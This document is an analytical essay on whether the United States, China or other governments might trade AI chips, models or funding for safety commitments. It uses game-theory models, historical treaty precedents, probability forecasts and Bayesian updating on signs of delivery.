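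*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before the third summit, held in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. It also notes that Trump avoided new guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen, Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

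Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government has explained how that will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Details of the incident channel were also missing two days before the summit, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

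The United States made it harder for China to get advanced chips with a new rule that took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere that rent Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Data centres already above that limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

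The UN's economic committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57 in November, over objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). That article reports 47 abstentions, while Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports 42 and lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The draft calls for wider access to AI for developing countries, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026). The full General Assembly was due to consider it in December.

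The reports do not describe any safety commitment that a country must make to get this access, or say which governments must provide it. The vote is a better guide to the politics. Many countries want access, but the United States, whose companies could supply much of it, objects to the forum where those countries have the most votes. An agreement to trade access for safety commitments is therefore more likely to come from a small group of governments than from the UN.

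American export licensing is the closest existing equivalent to such a bargain. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies now have to identify their end users to keep buying chips. The host governments have an interest in helping, and Malaysia has said it will not let anyone use it to get around export controls. But these conditions are meant to keep chips away from China, and a Malaysian company could meet them all without testing any model for safety. A forecast question about safety commitments should exclude them, or someone could argue that the answer is already yes.

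### When it pays to deliver

A simple model shows when a provider has reason to keep its side of a bargain. Suppose a provider and a recipient exchange help for cooperation every year, with no fixed end date. The provider gains b each year from the recipient's cooperation, for example because inspections reassure it, and pays c to deliver the help. It multiplies the value of anything a year away by d, a number between 0 and 1 that reflects impatience and the chance that the deal will not last another year. If the provider fails to deliver, the recipient stops cooperating the following year and never resumes.

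A provider that always delivers earns b − c every year, which is worth

(b − c) + d(b − c) + d²(b − c) + … = (b − c) ÷ (1 − d).

A provider that defaults saves c and still gets b in the year of the breach, then gets nothing. Delivering is at least as good when

(b − c) ÷ (1 − d) ≥ b, which simplifies to d × b ≥ c.

If b = 10 and c = 6, then at d = 0.9 delivering is worth 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 and defaulting is worth 10, so the provider delivers. At d = 0.5, delivering is worth 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8, which is less than 10, so the provider defaults.

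In this example, a government defaults if its d is below 0.6, which can happen even if it isn't especially impatient. A government that discounts next year by only 5% but sees a 40% chance that an election or a new law will end the deal has a d of 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57.

The result changes if the recipient cannot undo its concession, because in this model the provider then always does better by defaulting. Suppose the recipient has handed over a unique set of medical records that the provider can use forever. The provider gets b every year whether or not it honors its pledge, so defaulting is worth b ÷ (1 − d), which is always more than the (b − c) ÷ (1 − d) from honoring it.

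Many real concessions are partly reversible. If a share s of the benefit would survive a breach, the provider delivers when

d × b × (1 − s) ≥ c.

With b = 10, c = 6 and d = 0.9, a party defaults if it would keep more than a third of the benefit afterward. A pause in AI development creates this risk. If the United States broke its promise, China could resume training its models the next day, but it could not recover the months it had lost, and the United States would keep whatever lead it had gained.

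Slow detection also threatens the bargain. If the recipient keeps cooperating for n years, counting the year of the breach, the condition becomes dⁿ × b ≥ c.

| Example (b = 10, c = 6) | Left side of the condition | Does the provider deliver? |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.9 | 9.0 | Yes |
| d = 0.5 | 5.0 | No |
| d = 0.9, and half the benefit survives a breach | 4.5 | No |
| d = 0.9, and the recipient cooperates for five years before it stops | 5.9 | No |
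| d = 0.5, and a breach also costs the provider 3 a year elsewhere | 6.5 | Yes |

The last row adds reputation to the basic model. If a breach would also lead other countries to stop cooperating, and the government would lose r a year as a result, the condition becomes d × (b + r) ≥ c. A government with many similar agreements has more to lose than a government with only one. But reputation deters a breach only if outsiders can tell who broke the deal, and they still disagree about who broke the one with North Korea.

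The model also treats the provider as one decision-maker. In AI, a government might gain b from safer behaviour abroad while a company gives up c in computing power and sales. The company has no reason to care whether d × b exceeds c unless the government pays it, orders it to deliver or offers it something else. For much the same reason, the seabed treaty failed to attract the countries whose companies owned the technology.

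Other omissions matter less for a first estimate. The recipient may break its commitments first, or each side may sincerely believe that the other did. Costs and benefits change as the technology does. If both sides know a deal will end after five years, the provider has no future cooperation to lose by defaulting in the fifth year, and a recipient that foresees this may stop cooperating in the fourth. Governments also usually protest, negotiate and deliver late before they stop cooperating altogether.

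### What each side can take back

The recipient likewise has reason to keep its safety commitments as long as breaking them would mean losing valuable help. Permanent access protects the recipient if the provider changes its mind, but leaves the provider with no way to respond to a breach.

| Help | Who can withdraw it | When | Provider's leverage after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the recipient's country | The exporting government or seller can stop new chips, repairs and some software support | From the next shipment | Low at first, then rising as the chips age |
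| Access to a hosted model | The company, or its government by order | Within hours | High while the recipient depends on the model |
| Open-weight model | Nobody, for a version already published | Only by withholding the next version | Very low |
| Money | The government, company or fund that pays | Before the next payment | Depends on how much is still to come |

Hosted access fits the repeated model best because the recipient would notice a breach almost immediately, and either side could resume its part of the deal just as quickly. But the provider could use the recipient's dependence to demand new concessions, which is also the danger for the health ministry that built its clinics' software around a foreign AI model.

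With chips, the provider delivers most of the value up front, so the riskiest time for the recipient is before the shipment. Afterwards, the provider has to rely on the recipient's need for the next generation of chips to keep the recipient compliant. If chips stay useful for about five years, a recipient that receives them all in 2028 has little to lose by ending inspections in 2029, but more to lose in 2032, when it wants replacements. The provider may then be able to get further concessions for chips the recipient thought it had already been promised.

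Open-weight models are a poor incentive for safety commitments because countries that refuse the bargain can download them too. A developer could give the weights privately to one government, but nothing would physically stop that government from copying them or continuing to use them after breaking its commitments. Publishing a model is still a good way to help countries, but it can't secure a commitment that depends on the threat of withdrawing access.

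Money is a compromise for both sides, since the provider can pay in instalments and the recipient can spend each one as it likes. Past payment records are also more relevant to money than to any other kind of help. But the recipient still needs somebody willing to sell it chips or model access.

### Where AI differs from reactors, vaccines and refrigerants

Copying an AI model costs almost nothing, and serving one more user costs far less than building a reactor, so the provider's cost c can be low. This should make help with using AI more likely to arrive, but it does little for help with building frontier models. The owners of HFC-134a know-how could also have shared it many times, and they still resisted creating competitors.

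Commercial interest has a similar limit. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the United States is "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes. Companies that want new customers have an obvious reason to agree, as equipment makers did under the ozone treaty. But a very poor country that may not become a paying customer for decades is less attractive to them.

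Rival suppliers kept the reactors at Tarapur running after the United States held back fuel. The choice of suppliers is already wider for AI models. In October 2026 China published its "Xiong'an Vision", which calls for more open-source cooperation for developing countries (Mills, 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*). An American company that withholds a promised service risks losing the customer to a Chinese one. But the same competition gives a government less reason to accept inspections in return for American models. Competition among suppliers is therefore a reason to raise the forecast that help will arrive if a bargain is signed, and to lower the forecast that governments will sign it.

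Advanced chips are different because they have so few suppliers. Belfield notes that each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. He sees this concentration as an advantage because it would make a conditional chip agreement easier to enforce. But one government's change of policy could also stop deliveries to every recipient at once, and a country cut off from the best American-designed chips might find nothing comparable.

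The American record on export controls is not reassuring. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers for chip licences. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it rescinded most of it while adding new licence requirements for five countries. Some of these changes made access easier. For example, the November rule removed a planned control on exporting AI model parameters. But a government that wants to build a data centre over several years needs rules that stay the same, or at least change slowly.

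Scarcity would make pledges harder to honor, as it did with COVID-19 vaccines. It threatens hosted access as well as chip deliveries, because a company short of computing power can keep a promised service running but slow it down or limit each person's use.

Developers or their governments may also withhold models for security reasons, for example because a model can find flaws in other countries' software. Dennis and colleagues list wider access to dangerous capabilities among the main risks of benefit sharing. A country promised access to "frontier models" could receive all of them except the one it most wants, much as nuclear suppliers have withheld enrichment technology.

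Finally, AI technology goes out of date quickly. When Nvidia began shipping the H200 in 2024, a promise of H200s would have meant some of the best hardware available. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the H200 as a second-tier chip. In it, Bessent calls the H200 the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence, and says that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while trying to develop their own. A provider that kept its promise of H200s in 2026 could therefore get very little cooperation in return. Peaceful nuclear explosives also lost their appeal before anyone supplied them, though that took much longer.

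### When sharing speeds up a race

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe argue that sharing technology can intensify a race to develop risky technologies. A country far behind may decide that its chance of winning is too small to justify a dangerous effort. If shared technology brings it closer, it may decide the effort is worthwhile, and the leader may respond by cutting its safety work.

Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to the country that is behind, and racing costs it 10. With a 5% chance of winning, its expected prize is 5, less than the cost, so it stays out. If shared chips and training methods raise its chance to 30%, its expected prize rises to 30, so it joins. The leader, which had planned six months of safety testing, now faces a serious competitor and may cut the testing to three months.

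The argument is weak when applied to training Malawian civil servants or giving a Brazilian hospital access to a diagnostic model, because neither would make a country a frontier competitor. It is much stronger when applied to sending China the best chips. China is already racing, so sharing would not draw it into the race, but narrowing the gap could still lead both sides to take more risks.

A country may show restraint in return for a share in the gains if its safety commitments are easy to check and it believes its access will last. If it doubts either the checks or the access, it has good reason to use the shared technology to prepare for the end of the deal.

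Some kinds of help largely avoid this conflict. Methods for testing a dangerous model, which Bessent expected the two sides to exchange, make a developer's work safer without adding much computing power. Sharing them carries some risk, because they may reveal something about the provider's own models. But the United States would give up far less by sharing them with China than by sharing its best chips, so a forecaster should expect agreement on testing methods first.

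### Countries without frontier developers

To count in this forecast, a bargain must be a public text signed by the United States or China and at least one country without a frontier developer. The text must promise specific AI help and allow the provider to stop it if the recipient breaks specific safety commitments, which may be testing rules, inspections or limits on AI development. It need not be a treaty, but a vague joint statement does not count. Measures that only stop chips from reaching a third country do not count either.

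The forecasts below are judgements. The "early help" is everything that the agreement promises for its first two years.

| Question | Countries without frontier developers | United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Will the parties sign by the end of 2030? | 15–35% | 2–6% |
| If they sign, will at least 90% of the early help arrive by the end of the second year? | 30–50% | 10–25% |
| If they sign, will at least 25% of it arrive by the end of the third year? | 70–90% | 40–65% |
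| If at least 25% arrives, will the provider still supply at least half of what it promised for the fifth year? | 45–70% | 25–50% |

Countries without frontier developers vary greatly in what they can offer. Malaysia has data centres that Chinese companies use, including some that house chips for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The United States therefore has a good reason to want inspections there. Malawi can promise not to train a frontier model, but it is very unlikely to train one anyway, so the promise is worth little to a provider.

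A small bargain is still possible. In the model, a provider that gains only 1 a year will still deliver help that costs it 0.5 if d is at least 0.5. Poorer countries might therefore get courses and computing credits in return for adopting safety rules, while countries with data centres could ask for chips.

A small concession can also become harder to reverse over time. Suppose a country agrees not to develop advanced models of its own, and its best engineers leave over the next ten years. It could cancel the agreement, but it could not quickly build the industry it might have had. The provider would then lose little by letting the promised help shrink.

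The range for signature is low because neither possible provider seems eager. Trump has rejected global control of AI and dislikes strict regulation of it. China can offer open models without asking for inspections, which makes it a more attractive partner for governments that do not want to be inspected. Belfield expects the institutions he proposes for a conditional chip agreement to take years or decades to build. Recipients may also resist terms they did not write. Mills cites the UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the 193 member states took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives.

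The upper end, 35%, allows for a new American president in January 2029, with almost two years left to sign an agreement. It also reflects a loose definition, which a single agreement with Malaysia would meet. That agreement could develop from the licence conditions that Malaysia's data centres already face, and a provider might find it convenient to add testing rules for the models that run there.

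The delivery forecasts are higher than the earlier starting ranges for technology exchanged for restraint, which came from nuclear cases. A company can provide training or a hosted model much sooner than a consortium can build a reactor, and it may want the recipient as a customer. The top of each forecast range is reasonable for those kinds of help, but the bottom is safer for chips, which could become scarce or fall under a new export rule. The much lower range for technology that would create a competitor is a better fit for promises of closed model parameters or training methods.

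The fifth-year forecast starts from three earlier bargains. The United States began holding back Tarapur's fuel about 17 years after signing, the deal with North Korea lasted eight years, and the United States left the Iran deal after about three. Three breakdowns in 28 years is about 11% a year, which gives a bargain a 57% chance of lasting five years (25/28 to the fifth power). The rate may be lower for ordinary agreements, because these cases are famous partly for breaking down. It may also be higher for an AI bargain, because American chip policy has changed direction quickly and any agreement signed in 2027 or later would have to survive at least one presidential election to last five years. Yearly risks of 7% to 15% give a 45–70% chance of lasting that long.

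Multiplying the midpoints (0.25 × 0.80 × 0.575) gives about a 12% chance that governments sign a bargain by the end of 2030 and that it is still delivering in its fifth year. Most of the uncertainty is about whether governments will sign one.

### The United States and China

For the United States and China, the same definition applies, except that either country may be the provider. The most obvious trade is to give China better chips in return for safety commitments, but the two sides disagree about what those chips are for. Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks is for American laboratories to keep their lead. A government that believes this will see a chip shipment as a safety risk in itself, so its cost c is very high.

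Congress could block a deal even if a president wanted one. Tang reports that the House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and that senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chip sales to China. The senators' proposal would give lawmakers a role like the one they had over Tarapur's fuel.

China's interest may also be weaker than it seems. If its companies are ordering few H200s even with licences available, an offer of more H200s is unlikely to persuade China to accept inspections of its laboratories. The chips that might persuade it are the ones the United States is least willing to sell. Bessent thinks China's own chip industry is probably many years behind. If he is right, China still has reason to want the best foreign chips, but it also has reason to fear depending on a supplier that tightened its rules three days before the summit.

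One argument for a higher forecast is that the first AI dialogue took place within the trade negotiations, so officials who discuss safety are already in contact with officials who discuss what each country will sell. But the United States also wants other things from those negotiations. The White House is still pressing China on supplies of rare earths, the metals used in many electronic products, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If the United States ever loosens its chip controls as part of a deal, it will more likely do so in return for rare earths or purchases of farm goods than for AI safety. A forecast of 2–6% for signature allows for a change of leadership or a frightening accident.

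If the two countries did sign, some early help would probably follow, because neither leader would want an immediate failure, but the full amount is less likely to arrive on time. The fifth-year range implies a yearly breakdown risk of 13% to 24%. This is higher than the rate for the three older bargains because each side would keep looking for signs that the other was gaining an advantage. If the text were as vague as the "minimum guardrails", the two sides would also find it harder to agree on who had broken the deal first. Multiplying the midpoints gives a probability of a little under 1% that a bargain is signed by the end of 2030 and still delivering in its fifth year.

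A safety agreement that offers no access is much more likely. There is perhaps a 75% chance that either government will confirm by the end of 2027 that the incident channel is working, since both have already agreed to set it up and it costs almost nothing. The chance that they will publish a definition of a reportable incident by then is closer to 35%, because a precise definition could oblige each to reveal failures it would rather keep secret. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

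## Terms that change the odds, and signs that should change the forecast

The forecasts for an AI bargain cover wide ranges partly because no government has published a draft. Once a draft exists, a forecaster can check it for terms that made earlier promises easier to keep, then look for signs that the help is coming.

### What to look for in an agreement

Suppose a government offers 1,000 AI chips to another country's universities. In return, that country accepts inspections of its data centres and safety tests for the models it trains there.

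The agreement should state how many chips the provider owes, of what type and by when, so that a token shipment does not count as success. These details don't guarantee delivery, since most of the historical promises with both an amount and a date still fell short. They also make the deal rigid, because a chip named in 2027 may be outdated by 2029. Requiring a minimum performance for the delivery year solves that problem, but the provider then cannot know how much it will have to spend.

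Staged exchange helps when neither side wants to go first. The provider could send 250 chips after each of four successful inspections, so it would never risk more than a quarter of them at once. Earlier help that came in instalments, such as the ozone grants and North Korea's oil, mostly arrived. But staging slows delivery, and each stage gives a new government another chance to stop. The first 250 chips may also be too few for the work the universities had planned.

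Stages work best when each side's duties depend on the other's performance, which gives both a reason to continue. The ozone treaty linked poorer countries' compliance to the help they received, and it had a procedure for complaints. The deal with North Korea had no referee both sides trusted, and it collapsed with each blaming the other. Dennis and colleagues warn that conditions can also become a means of coercion. A provider might, for example, hold back chips to win an unrelated trade dispute. To limit both risks, the agreement could list the only breaches that justify suspension and name an outside panel to judge them.

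Assessed contributions, which each member owes under a formula, stop governments from waiting for one another to pay. The ozone and IAEA funds both collect most of their money through fixed shares. The IAEA's shares are officially voluntary, so a clear share may matter more than a legal duty to pay it. But governments that expect to be billed may agree on a smaller total.

A government cannot hand over chips or models that belong to a company, so the company should sign too. WHO's contracts with flu-vaccine makers are a useful precedent, although only a pandemic will test them and a government could still block exports. An AI agreement therefore needs the company to promise to supply the chips and its government to promise to license their export. Companies may want payment for signing, and the seabed treaty shows that a strict duty on companies can keep their home governments from joining.

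Independent measurement prevents a provider from judging its own performance. It helped the ozone fund's committee control its grants, but it did not keep the United States in the Iran agreement. Donors may resist it. Edwards (2023) writes in *How results-based financing failed to live up to the hype* that aid donors diluted the idea of paying for results so much that its greatest benefits never appeared. Inspections also cost money and may expose trade secrets.

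Hardware in the recipient's territory protects the recipient if the provider changes its mind, as the Tarapur reactors protected India. But the recipient has to pay the running costs. In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Zeoli (2026) puts power and data-centre space for an older Nvidia chip, the A100, at about $0.40 an hour. At that rate, running 1,000 A100s all year would cost about $3.5 million.

If access is permanent, the provider also loses its means of enforcing the safety rules. One compromise is to give the chips permanently but make repairs, software support and replacements depend on continued inspections. The agreement should also reserve computing time for local users, because a data centre can serve customers anywhere.

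A provider that accepts strict terms was probably more serious about its pledge to begin with. When a pledge includes such terms, a forecaster can therefore raise the estimated chance that it will be honored, even without knowing how much the terms themselves improve that chance.

### How vaccine bonds bring money forward

A provider can also pay in advance, or put money into an account that a third party controls and releases as each condition is met. This protects the recipient from a later government that does not want to pay, but the donor has to find all the money at the start. The International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm), a British charity launched in 2006, avoids this problem by borrowing against donors' promises. IFFIm (2024) describes the process:

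1. A donor government signs an irrevocable, legally binding agreement to pay Gavi, the vaccine alliance, a fixed amount each year, often for 20 years or more. Gavi transfers the right to those payments to IFFIm.
2. The World Bank, which manages IFFIm's finances, sells bonds backed by all the donors' pledges together. The bonds usually last three to five years.
3. IFFIm gives the proceeds to Gavi, which can spend them immediately.
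4. As the donors pay, IFFIm pays interest and repays the bonds. Many bonds fall due before the donors have finished paying, so it sells new ones to replace them.

If a donor pledges $100 million in ten equal yearly payments, the pledge is worth about $81 million today at 4% interest. In 2024 IFFIm could borrow up to 73.4% of the present value of its pledges, not counting money it borrowed and kept as cash, so it could give Gavi about $60 million at once. The rest protects investors, and IFFIm also keeps enough cash to cover a year of debt payments.

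Investors need the cushion because the pledges have one condition: donors pay less if a country in the programme falls at least six months behind on its debts to the International Monetary Fund. Pearson, Clarke and colleagues explain in *Evaluation of the International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm)* (2011) that this condition helped European donors keep the pledges out of their budget deficits until they paid.

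By April 2026, 11 governments had pledged about $9.7 billion, payable through 2037 (IFFIm, 2026). Gavi's *IFFIm Board Chair Report* (2026) says that IFFIm had delivered $6.6 billion to its programmes by July. IFFIm's bonds had raised more than $11 billion, but some of that repaid earlier bonds, so not all of it counts as aid.

Gavi has had no difficulty collecting the money due, according to GlobalCapital's *IFFIm begins review of its future as Lay hands reins to Baker* (2026). By contrast, the United States used to give Gavi large sums directly, but the Trump administration had paid it nothing by April 2026, Welch and Laub report in *Beyond the headline* (2026). This contrast probably exaggerates the effect of a binding pledge, since governments willing to sign one are likely to be more committed anyway. The United States never joined IFFIm, partly because US budget rules would count the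 whole of a multi-year pledge in the first year's budget.

One drawback of the method is the cost of interest. IFFIm paid bondholders $879 million in interest from 2006 to 2019, although income from investing its cash offset part of this. GlobalCapital calculates that up to 92% of donors' money could eventually reach Gavi's programmes. Another drawback is that an irrevocable pledge prevents later governments from moving the money to something they consider more urgent.

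### Could it work for compute?

Vaccines suit this method because a child vaccinated today stays protected while the donors are still paying. Chips lose value much faster. Zeoli finds that the rent for an A100 fell by about 18% a year over six years. At that rate, the rent would be 37% of its original level after five years and 14% after ten. He also estimates that a newer chip, the H100, would earn half of its six-year income in the first two years if bought in late 2023. If donors paid for chips over 20 years, they would still be paying long after the universities had replaced the chips.

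The decline is not steady, though. One-year rental contracts for the H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Old chips can also remain useful. According to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, the cloud company CoreWeave has signed contracts for A100s that run into 2029. An A100 may be enough for a university that only wants to adapt a small open-weight model.

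A compute fund could use five-year pledges, since lenders who finance chips usually want their money back within three to five years. If donors pledged $20 million a year for five years, the fund could raise about $65 million at once under the same interest rate and borrowing limit. That would help if recipients needed chips urgently, but a fund that bought everything in the first year would miss later price falls.

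For many recipients, the binding pledge would be more useful than the bond. A fund with guaranteed yearly payments could rent newer hardware as it appeared. The United Nations suggests that countries with little AI capacity start with a small amount of local computing power and use cloud services for the rest, which requires less money up front. Long-term bonds would be better for buildings, power connections and collections of local-language data, which keep their value longer than hardware does.

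Early money can also lower prices. IFFIm's financing helped Gavi secure a malaria vaccine at $2.99 a dose, according to an IFFIm (2026) newsletter. A compute fund would have less bargaining power because chipmakers, unlike malaria-vaccine makers, have many richer customers.

A compute fund might also struggle to attract donors. When Britain tried to create a similar facility for education, the EU's statistics agency required governments to count their donations when they pledged them, and a compute fund would probably face the same rule. The education facility instead uses donors' money to back guarantees for development-bank loans. A short-term credit line might be simpler, like the one at the European Investment Bank from which Gavi can draw up to €500 million against donor pledges.

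### Signs that delivery is getting closer

The signs below run from weakest to strongest for a government that is buying chips for another country.

| Sign | Meaning | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Budget line | The government has asked for the money | The legislature refuses |
| Appropriation | The legislature has approved the spending | The ministry delays or cancels it |
| Export licence | The provider's government allows the shipment | The licence covers too few chips, or nobody orders them |
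| Supply contract | A seller has agreed to an amount and a date | A shortage or new rule stops the shipment |
| Installed hardware | The chips are in the recipient's data centre | The recipient lacks electricity or engineers |
| Recorded use | People are running their work on the chips | They are not the people whom the provider promised to help |

Saudi Arabia's chip purchases show how much can change between an announcement and an export licence. In November 2025 the state-backed company Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Hours later, the US Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000, about 6% of that number (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). In October 2026 Humain announced a plan with Nvidia to install about 27,000.

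Humain's expanded deal with Nvidia would add 84 megawatts of computing capacity, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Counting the chips installed in Saudi Arabia would therefore overstate how much Saudi users gain. Systems with AMD chips are further along. The companies say these systems are already running and serving customers, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Humain pays for its chips, so its experience is weak evidence of how often donated chips arrive.

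In July 2026 the United States let the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there import advanced chips without a licence, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). For those buyers, a missing licence is therefore no longer a bad sign.

### Warning signs

A change of government matters most when the new leaders dislike the pledge and the payments still need their approval. New leadership at a company should usually shift the forecast less. After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down in November 2026, an analyst told Hancock he assumed the company would honor its existing Gulf contracts but announce fewer new deals.

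A new export rule can raise or lower the odds that a pledge is honored. Freifeld reports that when the Commerce Department loosened the rules for the UAE, it cited that country's help in the war with Iran and its large investments in the United States. A poor country that offers neither should not expect the same treatment. In November 2026, some members of Congress wanted to add several chip-control bills to the annual defence bill. A proposal like that is a mild warning sign, and a much stronger one if it becomes law.

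Relabelling old commitments as new ones is easier to miss because it doesn't reduce the headline total. Gavi announced more than $9 billion for 2026–30, but only $6 billion came from new pledges. Welch and Laub found that Britain, Germany and Norway had included $800 million of earlier commitments in pledges worth about $3 billion. For an AI programme, an unchanged staff list or budget code is a warning sign that existing work has been relabelled.

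### Updating by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, named after the 18th-century English minister Thomas Bayes, shows how far a sign should move a forecast. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance of "yes" divided by the chance of "no":

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the sign if the provider will keep its pledge, divided by the chance of seeing it if the provider will not.

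Suppose a forecaster gives a provider a 20% chance of keeping its pledge. The odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. The provider then signs a supply contract, and providers that keep their pledges are four times as likely to do this as those that don't. The new odds are 0.25 × 4 = 1, so the forecast rises to 50%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 such providers, 20 will keep their pledges and 80 will not. If 80% of the first group and 20% of the second sign a contract, each group will have 16 providers with contracts, so a provider with a contract has an even chance of keeping its pledge.

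A missing sign should also change the forecast. In this example, 68 providers have no contract, and only four of them will keep their pledges, so the forecast should fall from 20% to about 6% if the time for signing passes without a contract. Before then, a missing contract is much weaker evidence.

The best way to estimate the ratio is to look at similar pledges whose outcomes are known. Suppose seven of eight kept pledges had a supply contract a year before the deadline, but only two of ten broken ones did. With so few cases, it makes sense to apply Laplace's correction to each group, which gives 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80 and 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25. The ratio is therefore 3.2, which raises a 20% forecast to 44%.

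Often there are no such records, and the forecaster has to judge both how likely the sign is if the pledge will be kept and how likely it is if the pledge won't be. The second chance is easy to forget. A minister's speech in support of a pledge is weak evidence if 90% of ministers who will deliver give such speeches and 80% of those who won't deliver also do, because the ratio is only about 1.1. Trying several ratios also helps. Starting from 20%, a ratio of 2 gives 33% and a ratio of 8 gives 67%. Warning signs have ratios below 1. If a new export rule is only a quarter as likely when the provider will keep its pledge as when it won't, the rule lowers a 50% forecast to 20%.

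When two signs tend to occur together, multiplying their ratios counts some of the evidence twice. Ministries rarely sign supply contracts without an appropriation, for example. Suppose each of these signs has a ratio of 4 on its own. Multiplying the two would raise a 20% forecast to 80%, which is too high. The contract's ratio should be calculated only from pledges that already have an appropriation. If 90% of the kept pledges in that group and 60% of the broken ones go on to get a contract, the ratio is 1.5. The appropriation then raises the forecast from 20% to 50%, and the contract raises it to 60%.

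The same problem arises when five newspapers report one press release, because the five reports count as only one sign. Similarly, if the forecaster chose a starting estimate of 20% because the pledge had a budget line, finding that budget line again should not change the forecast.
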